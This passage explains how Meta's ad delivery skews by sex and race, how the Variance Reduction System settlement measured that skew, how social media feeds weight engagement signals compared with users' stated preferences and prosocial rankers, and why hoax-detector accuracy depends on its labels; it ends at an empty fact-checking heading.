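An advertiser on Facebook chooses a target audience, and Meta's software decides which members of that audience see the ad. In *Discrimination through optimization*, Ali, Sapiezynski and colleagues (2019) tested whether the software's decisions can skew who sees an ad by sex or race. They ran pairs of ads with the same targeting, so the advertiser's choice of audience can't explain a difference in who saw each ad.

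Facebook tells advertisers the sex and location of the people who saw an ad, but not their race. *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (Imana, Shen and colleagues, 2025) explains how auditors get around this. They take public voter records that list race and upload an audience with only Black voters from some regions and only white voters from the others. They can then tell a person's race from the region where that person saw the ad. Some auditors also swap the regions and repeat the test, in case location is causing the difference in delivery between Black and white voters.

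In *Equal Rights Center v. Meta is the most important tech case*, Brody (2025) gives the most striking results of the 2019 audit, from ads that all had the same targeting. Ads for lumber industry jobs reached an audience that was 90% male and 72% white. The audience was 85% female for supermarket cashier jobs and 75% Black for taxi driver jobs.

Ali and colleagues found that an ad's content and budget both contributed to the skew. Content matters because the software predicts which users will find an ad relevant, and budget matters because some groups cost more to reach. If more advertisers are competing for women's attention, for example, a small budget buys more views from men.

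These figures are seven years old and Meta has since changed its system, but several later audits also found skew. Brody describes a test in which University of Southern California researchers ran the same job ads on Facebook and LinkedIn. The audiences differed significantly by gender on Facebook but not on LinkedIn, so this kind of skew isn't inevitable. A Carnegie Mellon study of credit ads found a weaker effect, with 58% of neutrally targeted ads going to a greater percentage of men than of women. In 2024 Princeton researchers reported that Meta showed ads for public universities disproportionately to white users and ads for for-profit colleges disproportionately to Black users. Advertisers can't always correct the skew themselves. When a construction workers' union bought neutrally targeted ads that featured women, the audience was still two-thirds male.

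### Turning the law into a number

The Justice Department sued Meta in June 2022 under the Fair Housing Act, which bans discrimination in housing based on race, sex, religion, disability and several other characteristics. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's case page, *United States v. Meta Platforms*, Meta settled within a week. It paid a penalty of $115,054, the maximum under the Act, and agreed to build software called the Variance Reduction System. The settlement gave the two sides until the end of 2022 to agree on how much skew to allow, and they reached agreement in January 2023.

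The system compares two proportions. The *eligible ratio* is a group's share of all the ad impressions (single showings of an ad) that the eligible audience received from any advertiser in the past 30 days. The *delivery ratio* is the group's share of the impressions for the ad in question. The delivery variance is half the sum of the differences between them:

variance = ½ × Σ |eligible ratio − delivery ratio|

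Suppose women make up 60% of the eligible audience and 72% of those shown the ad. The variance is ½ × (|0.60 − 0.72| + |0.40 − 0.28|) = 0.12, or 12 points, which is over a 10-point limit. If the ad had 1,000 impressions, moving 120 of them from women to men would match the eligible audience exactly, and moving 20 would be enough to meet the limit.

The 60% is a share of impressions, so people who use Facebook more count for more. An audience of 50 women and 50 men has an eligible ratio of 60% for women if each woman saw 30 ads in the past month and each man saw 20.

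Users tell Meta their sex, but Meta has to estimate their race. It sorts people into four groups: Black, Hispanic, white and other. Austin (2023) says in *An Update on Our Ads Fairness Efforts* that Meta uses Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, a common method based on US Census statistics. The method starts with the racial make-up of people who share the user's surname and adjusts it for where the user lives. Suppose 50% of people with a certain surname are white, 45% are Black and 5% belong to other groups. Suppose also that the user's postal area is home to 4 in 10,000 of the country's Black residents and 1 in 10,000 of every other group. Multiplying each percentage by the matching figure gives 50 for white, 180 for Black and 5 for other groups, so the probability that the user is Black is 180/235, or 77%. Meta assigns a user to a group if the probability reaches 50%, so it would count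 this person as Black. It also adds random noise to the totals to stop anyone from working out an individual's estimate.

### Changing the bids

Once an ad has had enough impressions to measure, the system starts to adjust its bid in Meta's auction. According to Imana and colleagues, the auction multiplies the bid by the predicted chance of a click or other response, much as Bing's does, and then adds a score for the ad's quality.

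Suppose an ad's bid is $5, its quality score is worth 2 cents, and Meta's software estimates that one woman has a 3% chance of clicking and one man has a 2% chance. The ad's total score is 17 cents for her and 12 cents for him. If the best rival ad scores 14 cents for both, only the woman sees the first ad, although the advertiser targeted both.

The Variance Reduction System multiplies the bid. Raising the bid by 30% for the man would lift his score to 15 cents, so he would see the ad too. Lowering it by 30% for the woman would cut her score to 12.5 cents, and neither would see the ad. Both changes close the gap between men and women, but only the first gives someone an extra chance to find a home.

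A machine-learning model raises or lowers each bid. It receives the latest variance and a numerical summary of the user, but not the user's sex or race. The summary presumably contains some information related to both, because otherwise the model could not shift the audience in the right direction. Advertisers can't see the multiplier or what it costs them.

### The targets and the reviewer's reports

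Only some housing ads have to stay within the 10-point limit. In a joint letter to the court, the U.S. Department of Justice (2023) set out the share that must stay within 10 points and the share that must stay within 5. These targets rose in three stages. For example, the 10-point target for race went from 72.2% in April 2023 to 81.0% in December for ads with more than 1,000 impressions. The consulting firm Guidehouse checked the results every four months. The table shows the final targets for ads of this size and the results from two Guidehouse reports, both titled *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (March 2024 and October 2024).

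| Limit on variance | Target | September–December 2023 | May–August 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex, 10 points | 91.7% | 94.8% | 95.1% |
| Sex, 5 points | 84.5% | 86.9% | 89.0% |
| Race, 10 points | 81.0% | 82.3% | 85.5% |
| Race, 5 points | 61.0% | 63.4% | 68.8% |

Slightly lower targets apply when ads with 300 to 1,000 impressions are included. Meta met these too, though in late 2023 it cleared the 10-point target for race by only 1.2 points.

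The ad with a 12-point gap would therefore not break the rules by itself. Up to 8.3% of the larger ads could have gaps above 10 points for sex, and up to 19% could for race, with no limit on the size of those gaps. A woman who suspects that a landlord's ad went almost entirely to men can't use these targets to find out whether she is right.

Guidehouse's calculations matched Meta's to a tenth of a percentage point for every target. This is good evidence that Meta did the arithmetic correctly, but Guidehouse worked from totals that Meta supplied. It had no access to individual users' records and tested parts of the process on artificial data. Imana and colleagues note that Meta proposed and paid Guidehouse, with the Justice Department's consent, and that Guidehouse received no information about costs.

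The review found problems with the user samples Meta uses to measure the eligible audience. A sample normally has 6,000 users, but in late 2023 a fault left about a tenth of the samples with less than three-quarters of the users requested. Guidehouse treated 385 users as enough because this gives a margin of error of 5 points, compared with about 1.3 points for 6,000 users. The stricter limit is also 5 points, so a sample of 385 can easily put an ad on the wrong side of it. Guidehouse estimated how much the smallest samples could have inflated the results and concluded that Meta would have met its targets anyway.

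The share of ads within the limit also depends partly on the 50% cutoff for estimating race. Guidehouse found in its artificial data that a different cutoff would change this share. It accepted 50%, which is a sensible convention, because other researchers, companies and regulators use it.

### An independent test

Imana and colleagues tested the system's effect on real ads by running each ad twice, once labelled as a housing ad, which switches the system on, and once unlabelled. Because Meta requires advertisers to label housing ads, the researchers instead used ads for a hair product, golf, two universities, insurance and a financial product. Each copy ran for 24 hours on a budget of $20 and got about 1,500 impressions. The audiences came from North Carolina voter records, with equal numbers of Black and white men and women. The two copies went to separate audiences so that they would not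 bid against each other. The researchers compared delivery by sex and by race for each of the six ads on three pairs of audiences, making 36 comparisons.

The system clearly reduced racial skew. The variance for race was over 10 points in all 18 tests without the system, but with it the variance fell below 10 points for every ad and below 5 for 15 of them. The variance for sex had less room to fall, because it was already under 5 points for 15 of the 18 ads without the system.

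One part of this test is circular. The researchers couldn't see the eligible ratio, so they estimated it by averaging the delivery ratios of the ads that ran with the system on. Those ads were bound to look close to the estimate on average. But the researchers also checked how many of the voters on their lists Meta had matched to accounts. About 43% of the matched users were Black, close to the estimate of 42%, so the estimate is probably about right.

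The system also reduced the number of people an ad reached by 9.8% on average. The cost of reaching each person was 12.0% higher, largely because a fixed budget was spent on fewer people. In four of six tests with the hair product ad, both groups saw less of the ad when the system was on. Reducing one group's access without improving the other's is called *levelling down*, and the settlement does not prohibit it.

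The researchers also tested a simpler method, splitting the $20 into four $5 campaigns, one each for Black women, Black men, white women and white men. In the vast majority of comparisons, this reached more people in each group than a single campaign with Meta's system. The loss of reach therefore results from how Meta chose to meet the limit. But advertisers can't easily copy the method, because Meta bars them from targeting housing ads by gender. Meta would have to split the budget for them using its own estimates of race, and equal spending would not guarantee equal impressions.

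These were small, short campaigns for products other than housing, and the system took a few hours to start working, so its effect on a month-long apartment ad may differ.

Meta extended the system to job and credit ads in October 2023, without legally binding targets. The researchers tested it by labelling the hair product ad as a housing, job and credit ad in turn. Black users made up 60% to 65% of the audience without the system and 43% to 44% with a housing label. With a job or credit label, they made up 55% to 60%, and the variance stayed above 10 points. The test covered only one ad shown to three audiences, but it suggests that the binding targets mattered more than the software.

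### What matching shares can miss

Some of the limit's weaknesses come from counting impressions. If an ad appears once to each of 100 men and 100 times to one woman, women have half the impressions, so with an eligible ratio of 50%, the variance is zero. Imana and colleagues recommend counting people instead.

They also object to counting ads equally, because the largest campaigns account for most impressions. In a sample of about 33,000 political ads on Meta, the largest 19% received 79% of impressions. If housing ads are similar, Meta could have met the 81% target for race by reducing skew only in the smaller campaigns, which would have left most impressions unaffected. There is no evidence that it did this, but separate targets for large and small campaigns would prevent it.

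Meta measures sex and race separately, which could hide much more serious exclusion. Suppose an eligible audience has equal numbers of Black women, Black men, white women and white men, all of whom use Facebook equally often. If half of an ad's impressions go to Black men and half to white women, the shares by sex and by race both match the eligible audience, yet no Black woman has seen the ad. The limit also doesn't cover religion, disability, family status or national origin, although the Justice Department's complaint covered all of them.

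Even if Meta measured every group, matching shares would not guarantee fair access to housing or jobs. Kroll and colleagues point out that groups can receive equal shares while people within them are treated unfairly. For example, an ad for a nursing job could go to equal numbers of men and women, but to men with nursing licences and women without them. The variance would be zero even though hardly any of the women could take the job.

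The eligible audience, which serves as the baseline, can be unfair too. If a landlord advertises only around a suburb where 90% of residents are white, an audience that is 90% white matches the baseline exactly. The limit covers Meta's delivery of the ad but not the advertiser's targeting.

People also disagree about whether the shares should match at all. According to Brody, who led the legal team that developed a current lawsuit against Meta, the company says it shows people the ads most relevant to them. If women in an area are more likely to be looking for an apartment, an audience that is 72% women could serve people's needs better than one that is 60%. Brody responds by citing *Henderson v. United States* (1950), a case about racial segregation on trains, in which the Supreme Court ruled that low demand from a group was "no answer to the particular passenger who is denied service".

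This is a good argument against steering ads by race or sex, but it also shows a limit of Meta's remedy. A man who needs an apartment and never sees the ad isn't helped when men as a group receive the right share. One alternative is to ask users for their preferences about ads for economic opportunities and act on them, as Ebadolahi (2025) recommends in *Addressing Discrimination in Social Media Ad Delivery*. Imana and colleagues suggest letting people turn off relevance predictions for housing, job and credit ads.

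A crude limit may be much better than none. A reviewer can apply it to thousands of ads without deciding who should see each one, and the housing tests suggest that it changed what Meta's software did. Most of its faults have remedies that are just as easy to check, such as counting people, measuring combined groups and requiring that total reach not fall. The nursing example is harder to fix, because the rule would need to specify who is qualified for each job. Group parity is at best a partial specification, and anyone who thinks that relevance justifies some skew would not accept it even as a partial one.

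### After the settlement

The settlement (U.S. Department of Justice, 2022) bound Meta only until it expired on June 27, 2026. Neither Meta nor the Justice Department appears to have announced an extension or said whether the system is still running. Unless they extended the settlement, Meta no longer has to meet its targets or submit to its reviews. The Fair Housing Act still applies, but it contains no 10-point limit. The most recent results on the Justice Department's case page, last updated in January 2025, are for August 2024, 22 months before the settlement expired.

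Private lawsuits continue over other kinds of ads. Samantha Liapes sued Facebook in 2020, alleging that it had withheld insurance ads from her because of her age and sex. A California appeals court revived the case in September 2023, according to Tech Policy Press. The state's Supreme Court then declined to review the ruling, as reported in Outten & Golden's *Supreme Court of California Denies Facebook’s Request to Review Liapes v. Facebook*, so the case could proceed.

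In February 2025 the Equal Rights Center, a civil rights group, sued Meta in Washington, D.C., over the skew in ads for universities. That July the court refused to dismiss any part of the case, according to the Washington Lawyers' Committee's *ERC Wins Motion to Dismiss Lawsuit Challenging Meta for Discrimination in Advertising*. The group argues that Meta breaks the city's human rights law, and also its consumer protection law, by telling users that ads are relevant to them as individuals while steering ads by race. The rulings in California and Washington only allowed the cases to continue, and the plaintiffs still have to prove that Meta discriminated.

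Suing the advertiser looks harder than suing Meta. In October 2025 a California appeals court rejected a Facebook user's claim against Woodbury University over the delivery of its ads (Goldman, 2025, *Court Dismisses Discrimination Claims from Facebook User Who Didn’t Get Wanted (?) Ads*). The user alleged that Facebook's software discriminates no matter which audience an advertiser selects. The court reasoned that, if so, the university had not substantially helped Facebook discriminate.

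## Ordering social media feeds: engagement, stated preferences and social effects

Reviewers could check Meta's housing ads against a numerical limit, but no comparable number exists for the ordinary posts in a feed. Platforms order these posts mostly by predicted *engagement*, which includes clicks, likes, replies, shares and viewing time. The two main alternatives are to judge a feed by what users say they want, known as their *stated preferences*, or by how it affects their attitudes and wellbeing.

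### How a feed scores posts

A feed usually puts posts in order in five steps:

1. Software collects candidate posts, often thousands of them.
2. A model predicts how likely the user is to take each of several actions on each post, such as liking it or replying.
3. The software multiplies each probability by a weight for that action.
4. It adds up the results to get one score per post.
5. It sorts the posts by score.

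Suppose a feed has two posts and counts only likes and replies.

| Post | Chance of a like | Chance of a reply | Score with equal weights | Score if a reply counts ten times as much |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.11 | 0.20 |
| B | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.44 |

Post A ranks first if likes and replies have equal weight, and post B ranks first if a reply counts as much as ten likes. They tie when a reply is worth two likes. The predictions are the same in each case, and only the company's view of how much a reply matters changes. If A is a photo of a friend's new baby and B is a jab at immigrants, that view determines which one the user sees first.

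Engineers can test the model's predictions against users' later actions, which serve as a test oracle. Among posts given a 10% chance of a like, about one in ten should get one. No comparable test shows whether the weights assigned to likes and other actions are correct. A company can find out by experiment which weights bring users back most often, but then it has to justify return visits as the goal.

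Facebook described this method in January 2021, when its feed served more than two billion people. *How does News Feed predict what you want to see?* (Lada, Wang and Yan, 2021) describes the ranking system as "incredibly complex, with many layers", but the formula that Social Media Today quoted from Facebook's account is a weighted sum of predictions. The formula's notation allows the weights to differ between users and posts, so the weight of a like relative to a reply may not be fixed.

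### The weights X has published

X, formerly Twitter, has gone further and published code. Its 2023 release left out many important parameters, but an accompanying file listed some weights. *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm?*, from NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics, reported that a reply counted as much as 27 retweets and a like as much as half a retweet, so a reply was worth 54 likes. If a like counts as 1, post B beats post A by 2.20 to 0.64. These weights can go out of date quickly. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* noted that platforms change their weights often, and that Twitter had already updated the file once since releasing it.

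The newer system has the same basic design. According to X, the feed draws on accounts the user follows and on the rest of the site. A model adapted from Grok, the language model of X's sister company xAI, predicts how likely the user is to take each action, and a post's final score is a weighted combination of these predictions.

*Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* (Antipov, 2026) reports that X added its actual ranking weights to its code on 13 August 2026. Copying a post's link counts 40 times as much as liking it. The code also contains bonuses for new authors, penalties for negative reactions and measures against monotonous feeds. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blog post about the code, gives a like a weight of 0.5, so copying a link would have a weight of 20. It also reports that the system collects a few thousand candidate posts, keeps 50 after scoring and shows the user 35.

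How much an action affects the ranking depends on both its weight and how often people do it. Copying a link has a weight of 20, but few people copy links, so copied links don't necessarily dominate the feed. If a post has a 4% chance of a like, which has a weight of 0.5, and a 0.1% chance that the user copies its link, each adds 0.02 to the score.

The release makes X easier to check. Pensler notes in *Auf GitHub* that it includes the system that filters problematic content. Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms* reports that people who posted at least ten times in the past month can download a file showing whether X has labeled their account or posts. Outsiders can look for mistakes in how the code combines its predictions, though they have to trust that X runs the code it published.

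### Engagement against stated preference

Engagement would be a good standard if people engaged mainly with what they wanted to see. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) tested this with 806 Twitter users in February 2023. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets from each person's engagement-ranked feed, and the researchers retrieved the ten most recent tweets from the accounts that person followed. Participants rated both sets, mixed together in random order. For each tweet, they reported the emotions it expressed, the emotions it made them feel, and whether they wanted to see tweets like it. For political tweets, they also reported whether the author was attacking the other side.

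The chronological feed is a useful comparison because people choose whom to follow. Somebody who follows angry accounts will see angry tweets in either feed, so if the engagement feed is angrier, the ranking is responsible for the difference.

Milli and colleagues measured the differences in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how much ratings vary. If ratings follow a bell curve, an increase of 0.47 SD moves a typical tweet from the 50th percentile to the 68th. The table compares the engagement feed with the chronological one.

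| Rating | All tweets | Political tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Anger the author expressed | +0.47 | +0.75 |
| Anger the reader felt | +0.27 | +0.37 |
| Reader wants to see tweets like this | +0.06 | −0.18 |

The tweets in the engagement feed were also more partisan and more hostile to political opponents, each by 0.24 SD. They made readers feel worse about the other side (0.17 SD) and slightly better about their own (0.08 SD). Readers also felt more anger, sadness, anxiety and happiness, the four emotions in the survey. The researchers had expected the engagement feed to leave people happier and less angry, since a company that wants users to return has a reason to please them.

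Users slightly preferred the engagement feed overall, so engagement has some value as a proxy for what users want. But they preferred the political tweets in the chronological feed, even though Twitter's own experiments had found that people spend more time on the site with the engagement feed.

Milli and colleagues then simulated a feed ranked by stated preference. Each tweet scored 1 if the user wanted to see more like it, 0 if the user was indifferent and −1 if not. The top ten of each person's roughly 20 tweets made up the new feed. It was less angry, less partisan and happier than the engagement feed.

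It also had a serious drawback. Nearly all the reduction in hostility came from removing attacks on the user's own side, while attacks on the other side stayed about as common. The feed also contained fewer tweets from political opponents. If a Democrat says yes to a tweet mocking Republicans and no to one mocking Democrats, ranking by her answers removes only the hostility toward Democrats.

The small pool of tweets may have caused some of this. The engagement algorithm had selected about half of them, so there may have been few civil tweets from the other side to choose from. When the researchers broke ties in favour of less hostile tweets, the feed became much less hostile without becoming more one-sided. This fix is promising, but the rule against hostility came from the researchers, not from the users' answers. The researchers also had not committed to the simulation in advance, and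 the participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in general.

### What users ask for

Answering yes or no to each tweet is a crude way to state a preference. In *Social Media Feed Elicitation*, Popowski, Wu and colleagues (2026) had 400 people describe a whole feed for Bluesky, a social network that lets users build their own feeds. Everyone began by writing a description. A language model then interviewed some of them about the feed's purpose, its topics and the qualities that would make a post welcome or unwelcome. The others received similar instructions but no interview. Software used the descriptions to filter and rank real Bluesky posts.

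Of those interviewed, 48% preferred the resulting feed, 29% preferred the feed from their first description and 23% were neutral. Preferences split almost evenly in the group without an interviewer, so the improvement came from the interview and not just from a second attempt. The preference for the interview feed was strongest among people whose first description left out their more specific or unusual wishes. Someone who asks for light humour, for example, may not have thought about how much sarcasm to allow.

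The interview helps one person write a better specification for one feed. But the study compared two descriptions by the same person and didn't offer an engagement-ranked feed as an alternative, so it doesn't show whether people would keep using the feed they asked for once a more gripping one was available.

Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026), in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, studied Americans aged 18 to 24 whose behaviour didn't match their stated preferences. Of the 38 people who passed the other checks, 34 showed such a gap, and the researchers analysed interviews with 20 of those 34. These participants said they wanted high-quality news but often engaged with posts from sources that the rating company NewsGuard considers unreliable. They blamed the algorithm for putting engagement ahead of quality.

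Each participant then built a news feed for a fictional person. The researchers chose this method because people may overstate their own standards. The feeds were higher in quality than one designed to maximise engagement, and participants found them more satisfying. Participants valued accuracy and diversity but also included posts the fictional person would enjoy. This is good evidence that young people can balance several goals when asked, but weaker evidence about what they want for themselves, because it is easier to choose worthy reading for someone else.

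People can also be wrong about what a feed does for them. The University of Copenhagen's *Alternative SoMe algorithms can help users form more accurate and less polarized* describes an experiment in which 500 Americans voted on 72 short posts about six topics. Another 1,000 people, half liberal and half conservative, gave their views on the topics, read feeds of three posts and then gave their views again.

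People who saw posts that their own political side had approved ended up with more polarised and less accurate beliefs than people who saw any other selection, yet they rated their posts as more insightful. Posts that the researchers expected to improve accuracy did so, compared with both random and engagement-based selections. The feed had only three posts, so the experiment can't show how large these effects would be in daily use. But it shows that a feed could score well on users' own ratings while leaving them worse informed.

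### The Prosocial Ranking Challenge

Some researchers have judged feeds by their effects on society. The largest test of this kind is by Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*. They held a competition for new ranking algorithms, and a panel of experts helped choose three of the entries. The team added two of its own. The five rankers changed the feed in different ways:

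- *Uprank Bridging* moved up posts and comments that software rated highly for qualities such as reasoning, curiosity, compassion and respect.
- *Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic* did the same and also moved down insults, threats, fearmongering and moral outrage.
- *Challenging Stereotypes* replaced the most political fifth of posts with ones that defy party stereotypes, such as a prominent conservative expressing support for a Democratic politician.
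- *Diverse Approval* replaced posts on political and social issues with ones that a language model predicted both average Republicans and average Democrats would find valuable.
- *Add News* inserted posts from 95 reliable news outlets with a range of political leanings, up to 15% of the feed.

The experiment ran from September 2024 to February 2025, which included the US presidential election. A browser extension sent the posts from each participant's Facebook, X and Reddit feeds to the researchers' server, which returned them in a new order or with some posts replaced. The final sample had 9,386 people. The researchers randomly assigned two-sevenths of participants to a control group that kept the platforms' own rankings and one-seventh to each ranker. Everyone's posts passed through the server with the same delay, so a slower feed can't explain the results.

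The researchers had announced ten main outcomes in advance. They found statistically significant effects on three: polarisation, reported experience and time spent. They found none on general wellbeing, empathy with the other party, knowledge of the news, support for political violence or beliefs about the other party's support for it.

The table gives the estimated effects compared with the control group. Polarisation and experience are in standard deviations, and time is in minutes per day. An asterisk marks results that would occur less than 5% of the time if the ranker had no effect.

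| Ranker | Polarisation | Experience | Facebook time | X time | Reddit time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | −0.015 | −0.025 | −0.30 | +0.15 | −0.19 |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | −0.042* | −0.016 | −0.37* | +0.48* | −0.22* |
| Challenging Stereotypes | −0.020 | −0.064* | −0.46* | +0.36* | −0.14 |
| Diverse Approval | −0.011 | −0.010 | +0.06 | −0.51* | +0.01 |
| Add News | −0.044* | −0.068* | −0.38* | +0.19 | −0.04 |
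| All five, as published | −0.027* | −0.038* | −0.37* | +0.32* | −0.20* |

**Polarisation.** The index combines how warmly people feel towards each party's voters, on a scale from 0 to 100, with how comfortable they are having friends from each party. The average effect of 0.027 SD would move a typical person only from the 50th percentile to the 49th. The gap in warmth between the parties averaged about 40 points and fell by 1.5. Stray and colleagues point out that the US gap has grown by about 0.6 points a year, so this would undo about two and a half years of growth. However, the 1.5-point estimate is not statistically significant at the 5% level on its own.

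The estimated effects of all five rankers were in the same direction, which makes a real effect more believable, but the experiment was too small to show which ranker worked best. Diverse Approval, the closest of the five to *bridging* (favouring posts that opposing groups both approve of), had the smallest estimated effect. It relied on a language model's predictions of approval, which the researchers hadn't systematically checked against real people's opinions.

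**Experience.** The researchers asked whether people had recently learned something useful on each platform, made a meaningful connection, seen something that affected them negatively or seen content that was bad for the world. The treated groups gave slightly worse answers, mainly because of Add News and Challenging Stereotypes. One suggested explanation is that both rankers added posts from accounts that participants didn't follow. *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement*, the Prosocial Ranking Challenge team's summary, also suggests that more news about the other side is depressing. The team acknowledges that it didn't refine the rankers through trials with users, as a company would.

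Participants spent about 6 minutes a day on Facebook, 3 on X and 2 on Reddit, so the published changes amount to roughly 7% less time on Facebook, 11% more on X and 11% less on Reddit. The team doesn't know why time rose only on X.

The published time figures for all five rankers together should be read with caution, because they match the figures for the two Uprank Bridging rankers alone to within 0.001 minutes. This is probably because the statistical model compares people only if they signed up on the same day and had reached the same day of the experiment on the same date. The control group's day count generally began in September, but the other three rankers started in October, so most of their users had no matching controls. A simple average of the five separate estimates gives smaller changes of −0.29 minutes on Facebook, +0.13 on X and −0.12 on Reddit. This average hides that Diverse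 Approval cut time on X by half a minute.

About 17,000 people installed the extension, but only 3,739 completed the final survey. Dropout was similar across the groups, so it probably didn't cause the differences between them, but the people who stayed may not resemble typical users. The rankers worked only on desktop computers, while most people use social media mainly on their phones.

Stray and colleagues expect larger effects if a platform adopted one of these rankers for everyone. The ranker would reach people's phones, less polarised users would share less polarising posts, and writers would adapt to what the ranker promotes. Writers could also adapt in unwanted ways. The team dropped a classifier for "nuance" because it mostly measured comment length. If a platform had used that classifier, writers could have moved their posts up the feed by padding them.

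Members of the team have since worked on giving users more control. *Meet the algorithm you can actually control and understand* (DiResta and Kramer, 2026) introduces MySky, a Bluesky feed that lets people see how it ranks posts and change the ranking.

### Why other experiments found different effects

Two similar experiments also reduced polarisation. Stray and colleagues report that Piccardi and colleagues moved polarising posts down in people's X feeds for ten days and narrowed the gap in feelings towards the parties by 2.1 points. Levy had earlier asked Facebook users to subscribe to news outlets from the opposing political side, which narrowed the gap by 0.96 points. The Challenge narrowed it by 1.5 points, which is between the two results.

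Other experiments detected no effect on polarisation. Around the 2020 US election, researchers working with Meta gave some Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed. In separate experiments, they removed reshared posts or showed fewer posts from like-minded sources. Gauthier and colleagues moved X users between the algorithmic and chronological feeds and found mixed results for engagement and political opinions, but no change in polarisation.

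The Prosocial Ranking Challenge team thinks the experiments had different results because they tested different algorithms. A chronological feed removes the platform's ranking without favouring constructive posts, and showing less from like-minded sources doesn't ensure that the posts from the other side are good. This explanation is plausible, but the experiments also differed in their platforms, dates and participants, and the effects are so small that some experiments could have missed them.

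The results from X seem to conflict with those of Milli and colleagues, who found that the engagement feed made people feel worse about the other side, but the two studies measured different things. Milli and colleagues asked about feelings straight after each tweet, while Gauthier and colleagues measured more general attitudes. A tweet can briefly annoy someone without changing their overall opinion of the other side.

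Removing unpleasant posts can make people feel worse. In *Social Media Toxicity and Mental Health*, Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Capozza and colleagues (2026) followed 664 people on Facebook, X and Reddit. For some of them, a browser extension hid every post or comment that software predicted at least a third of readers would call toxic. After six weeks, their symptoms of anxiety and depression were 0.15 standard deviations worse than the control group's. The share with at least moderate symptoms rose by 12 percentage points.

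Loneliness rose by 0.34 SD in the group with the toxicity filter. Some control participants lost a similar share of posts at random, and their mental health didn't change, so a shorter feed can't explain the filter's effect on mental health. That effect was larger for people who got more of their feed from peers and less from big accounts or organisations. The researchers infer that people still learn from a friend's rude post what their friends are arguing about.

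The Challenge found no effect on wellbeing from moving toxic posts down the feed. The two studies' results don't necessarily conflict, because users can still find a post that has been moved down, and the studies' questions about mental health differed. But the toxicity experiment is a reason not to assume that a less toxic feed is better without measuring its effects on users.

### Whether one ordering can win on every measure

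No feed can be best on two measures that rank any pair of posts in opposite orders. Suppose a user is more likely to reply to post B but says she would rather see post A. Whichever post comes first, the feed does worse on one measure than it could have. Engagement and stated preference clearly rank some political tweets in opposite orders.

A more modest goal is to beat the current feed on every measure, and the Challenge's results don't rule this out. People whose feeds used the Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic ranker became less polarised and spent more time on X, with no significant change in their reported experience. X's own ranking may therefore have left room to improve both polarisation and time. The same ranker reduced time spent on Facebook, so Meta would have to accept that loss if it adopted the ranker. Add News had the largest estimated effect on polarisation but the worst effect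 on people's experience.

Even if a feed moved every measure in the hoped-for direction, whether that was an improvement would depend on who was judging. X would count an extra half-minute of use a day as a success, while a user trying to cut down would count it as a failure. Party organisers would be unlikely to welcome all of the fall in polarisation, because about half of the estimated fall came from people feeling cooler towards their own party.

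### What announcing outcomes in advance settles

Stray and colleagues *preregistered* their study, meaning they publicly recorded the outcomes and the main analysis before the rankers started. This guards against the common abuse of reporting only significant results. If a study has ten independent outcomes and no real effects, there is a 40% chance that at least one will pass the usual 5% test, and a researcher who reported only that one would seem to have discovered something. Because the Challenge published its list of outcomes, readers know how many showed no significant effect.

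A stricter test divides the 5% threshold by the number of outcomes, which gives 0.5%. The worse experience and the extra time on X pass this test, but the fall in polarisation does not, because a result that large would occur about 2% of the time by chance. The finding in the paper's title is therefore the least certain of the three. However, this correction is severe, and the agreement among the five rankers supports the finding, so a small real effect still seems more likely than none.

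The researchers departed from their preregistered plan in two ways. A software fault ruined one of the planned measures of engagement, so they substituted another. They also merged two planned outcomes, meaningful connections and general experiences, into a single index. They disclosed both changes, and readers can judge them because the original plan is public.

Preregistration also doesn't show that researchers chose the right outcomes. In the toxicity experiment, the increase in loneliness was more than twice as large as the effect on mental health, but loneliness was not on the Challenge's list. The closest item was meaningful connections, and the published figure for the merged index doesn't show whether those worsened.

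## Detecting hoaxes and checking claims

A hoax detector seems to have a clearer task than a feed, because a claim is either true or false, while people can reasonably disagree about what a feed should achieve. The detector's specification could be one sentence: flag a post if, and only if, what it claims is false. Testing a detector against that sentence requires working out exactly what each post claims and whether it is false. Both steps are harder than they look, and one early detector with remarkable results was tested without them.

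### Labels that follow the page

Tacchini, Ballarin and colleagues (2017), in *Some Like it Hoax*, classified Facebook posts by who had liked them, without looking at the content. They collected 15,500 posts from the second half of 2016, with likes from 909,236 users.

Their simpler method gives each user a weight, which is positive for users who mostly like genuine posts and negative for those who mostly like hoaxes. The method adds the weights of everyone who liked a post to get a total, y, and estimates the probability that the post is genuine as 1 / (1 + e^−y). If three users with weights of −1.5, −1 and 0.5 like a post, y is −2 and the estimated probability is 12%.

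This method provides no information about people who liked none of the labelled posts. A second method can assess them by passing information along chains of likes. If someone liked known hoaxes, that is evidence that the other posts they liked are hoaxes too, and those posts then provide evidence about the other people who liked them. Using only about 80 labelled posts, the second method classified the rest with more than 99% accuracy.

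That figure measures agreement with labels that nobody had checked post by post. Tacchini and colleagues started from a published list of Facebook pages, sorted into scientific pages and conspiracy pages. They labelled every post from 14 conspiracy pages a hoax and every post from 18 scientific pages genuine. The labels would therefore be wrong whenever a conspiracy page posted something true, such as the correct date of an eclipse, or a scientific page reported a study that was wrong.

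A classifier trained on these labels learns to distinguish the audiences of two kinds of page, which is fairly easy because 95% of the users with at least two likes had liked posts from only one kind. Suppose that 20% of the conspiracy pages' posts were true and 5% of the scientific pages' posts were false. A detector that identified every false claim would then score only 86%, because about 2,100 labels would be wrong, while one that only recognised the type of page would score 100%.

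Tacchini and colleagues also trained their classifiers on half of the pages and tested them on the other half. The second method still scored 99%, so it hadn't just memorised the followers of particular pages. But the labels on the unseen pages came from the same two categories, so this test couldn't show whether the method recognises false claims either. The results are good evidence that likes reveal what kind of page a post came from. Likes could therefore help a platform decide which pages to review first, but a reviewer would still have to check the claims.

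### What professional fact-checkers do

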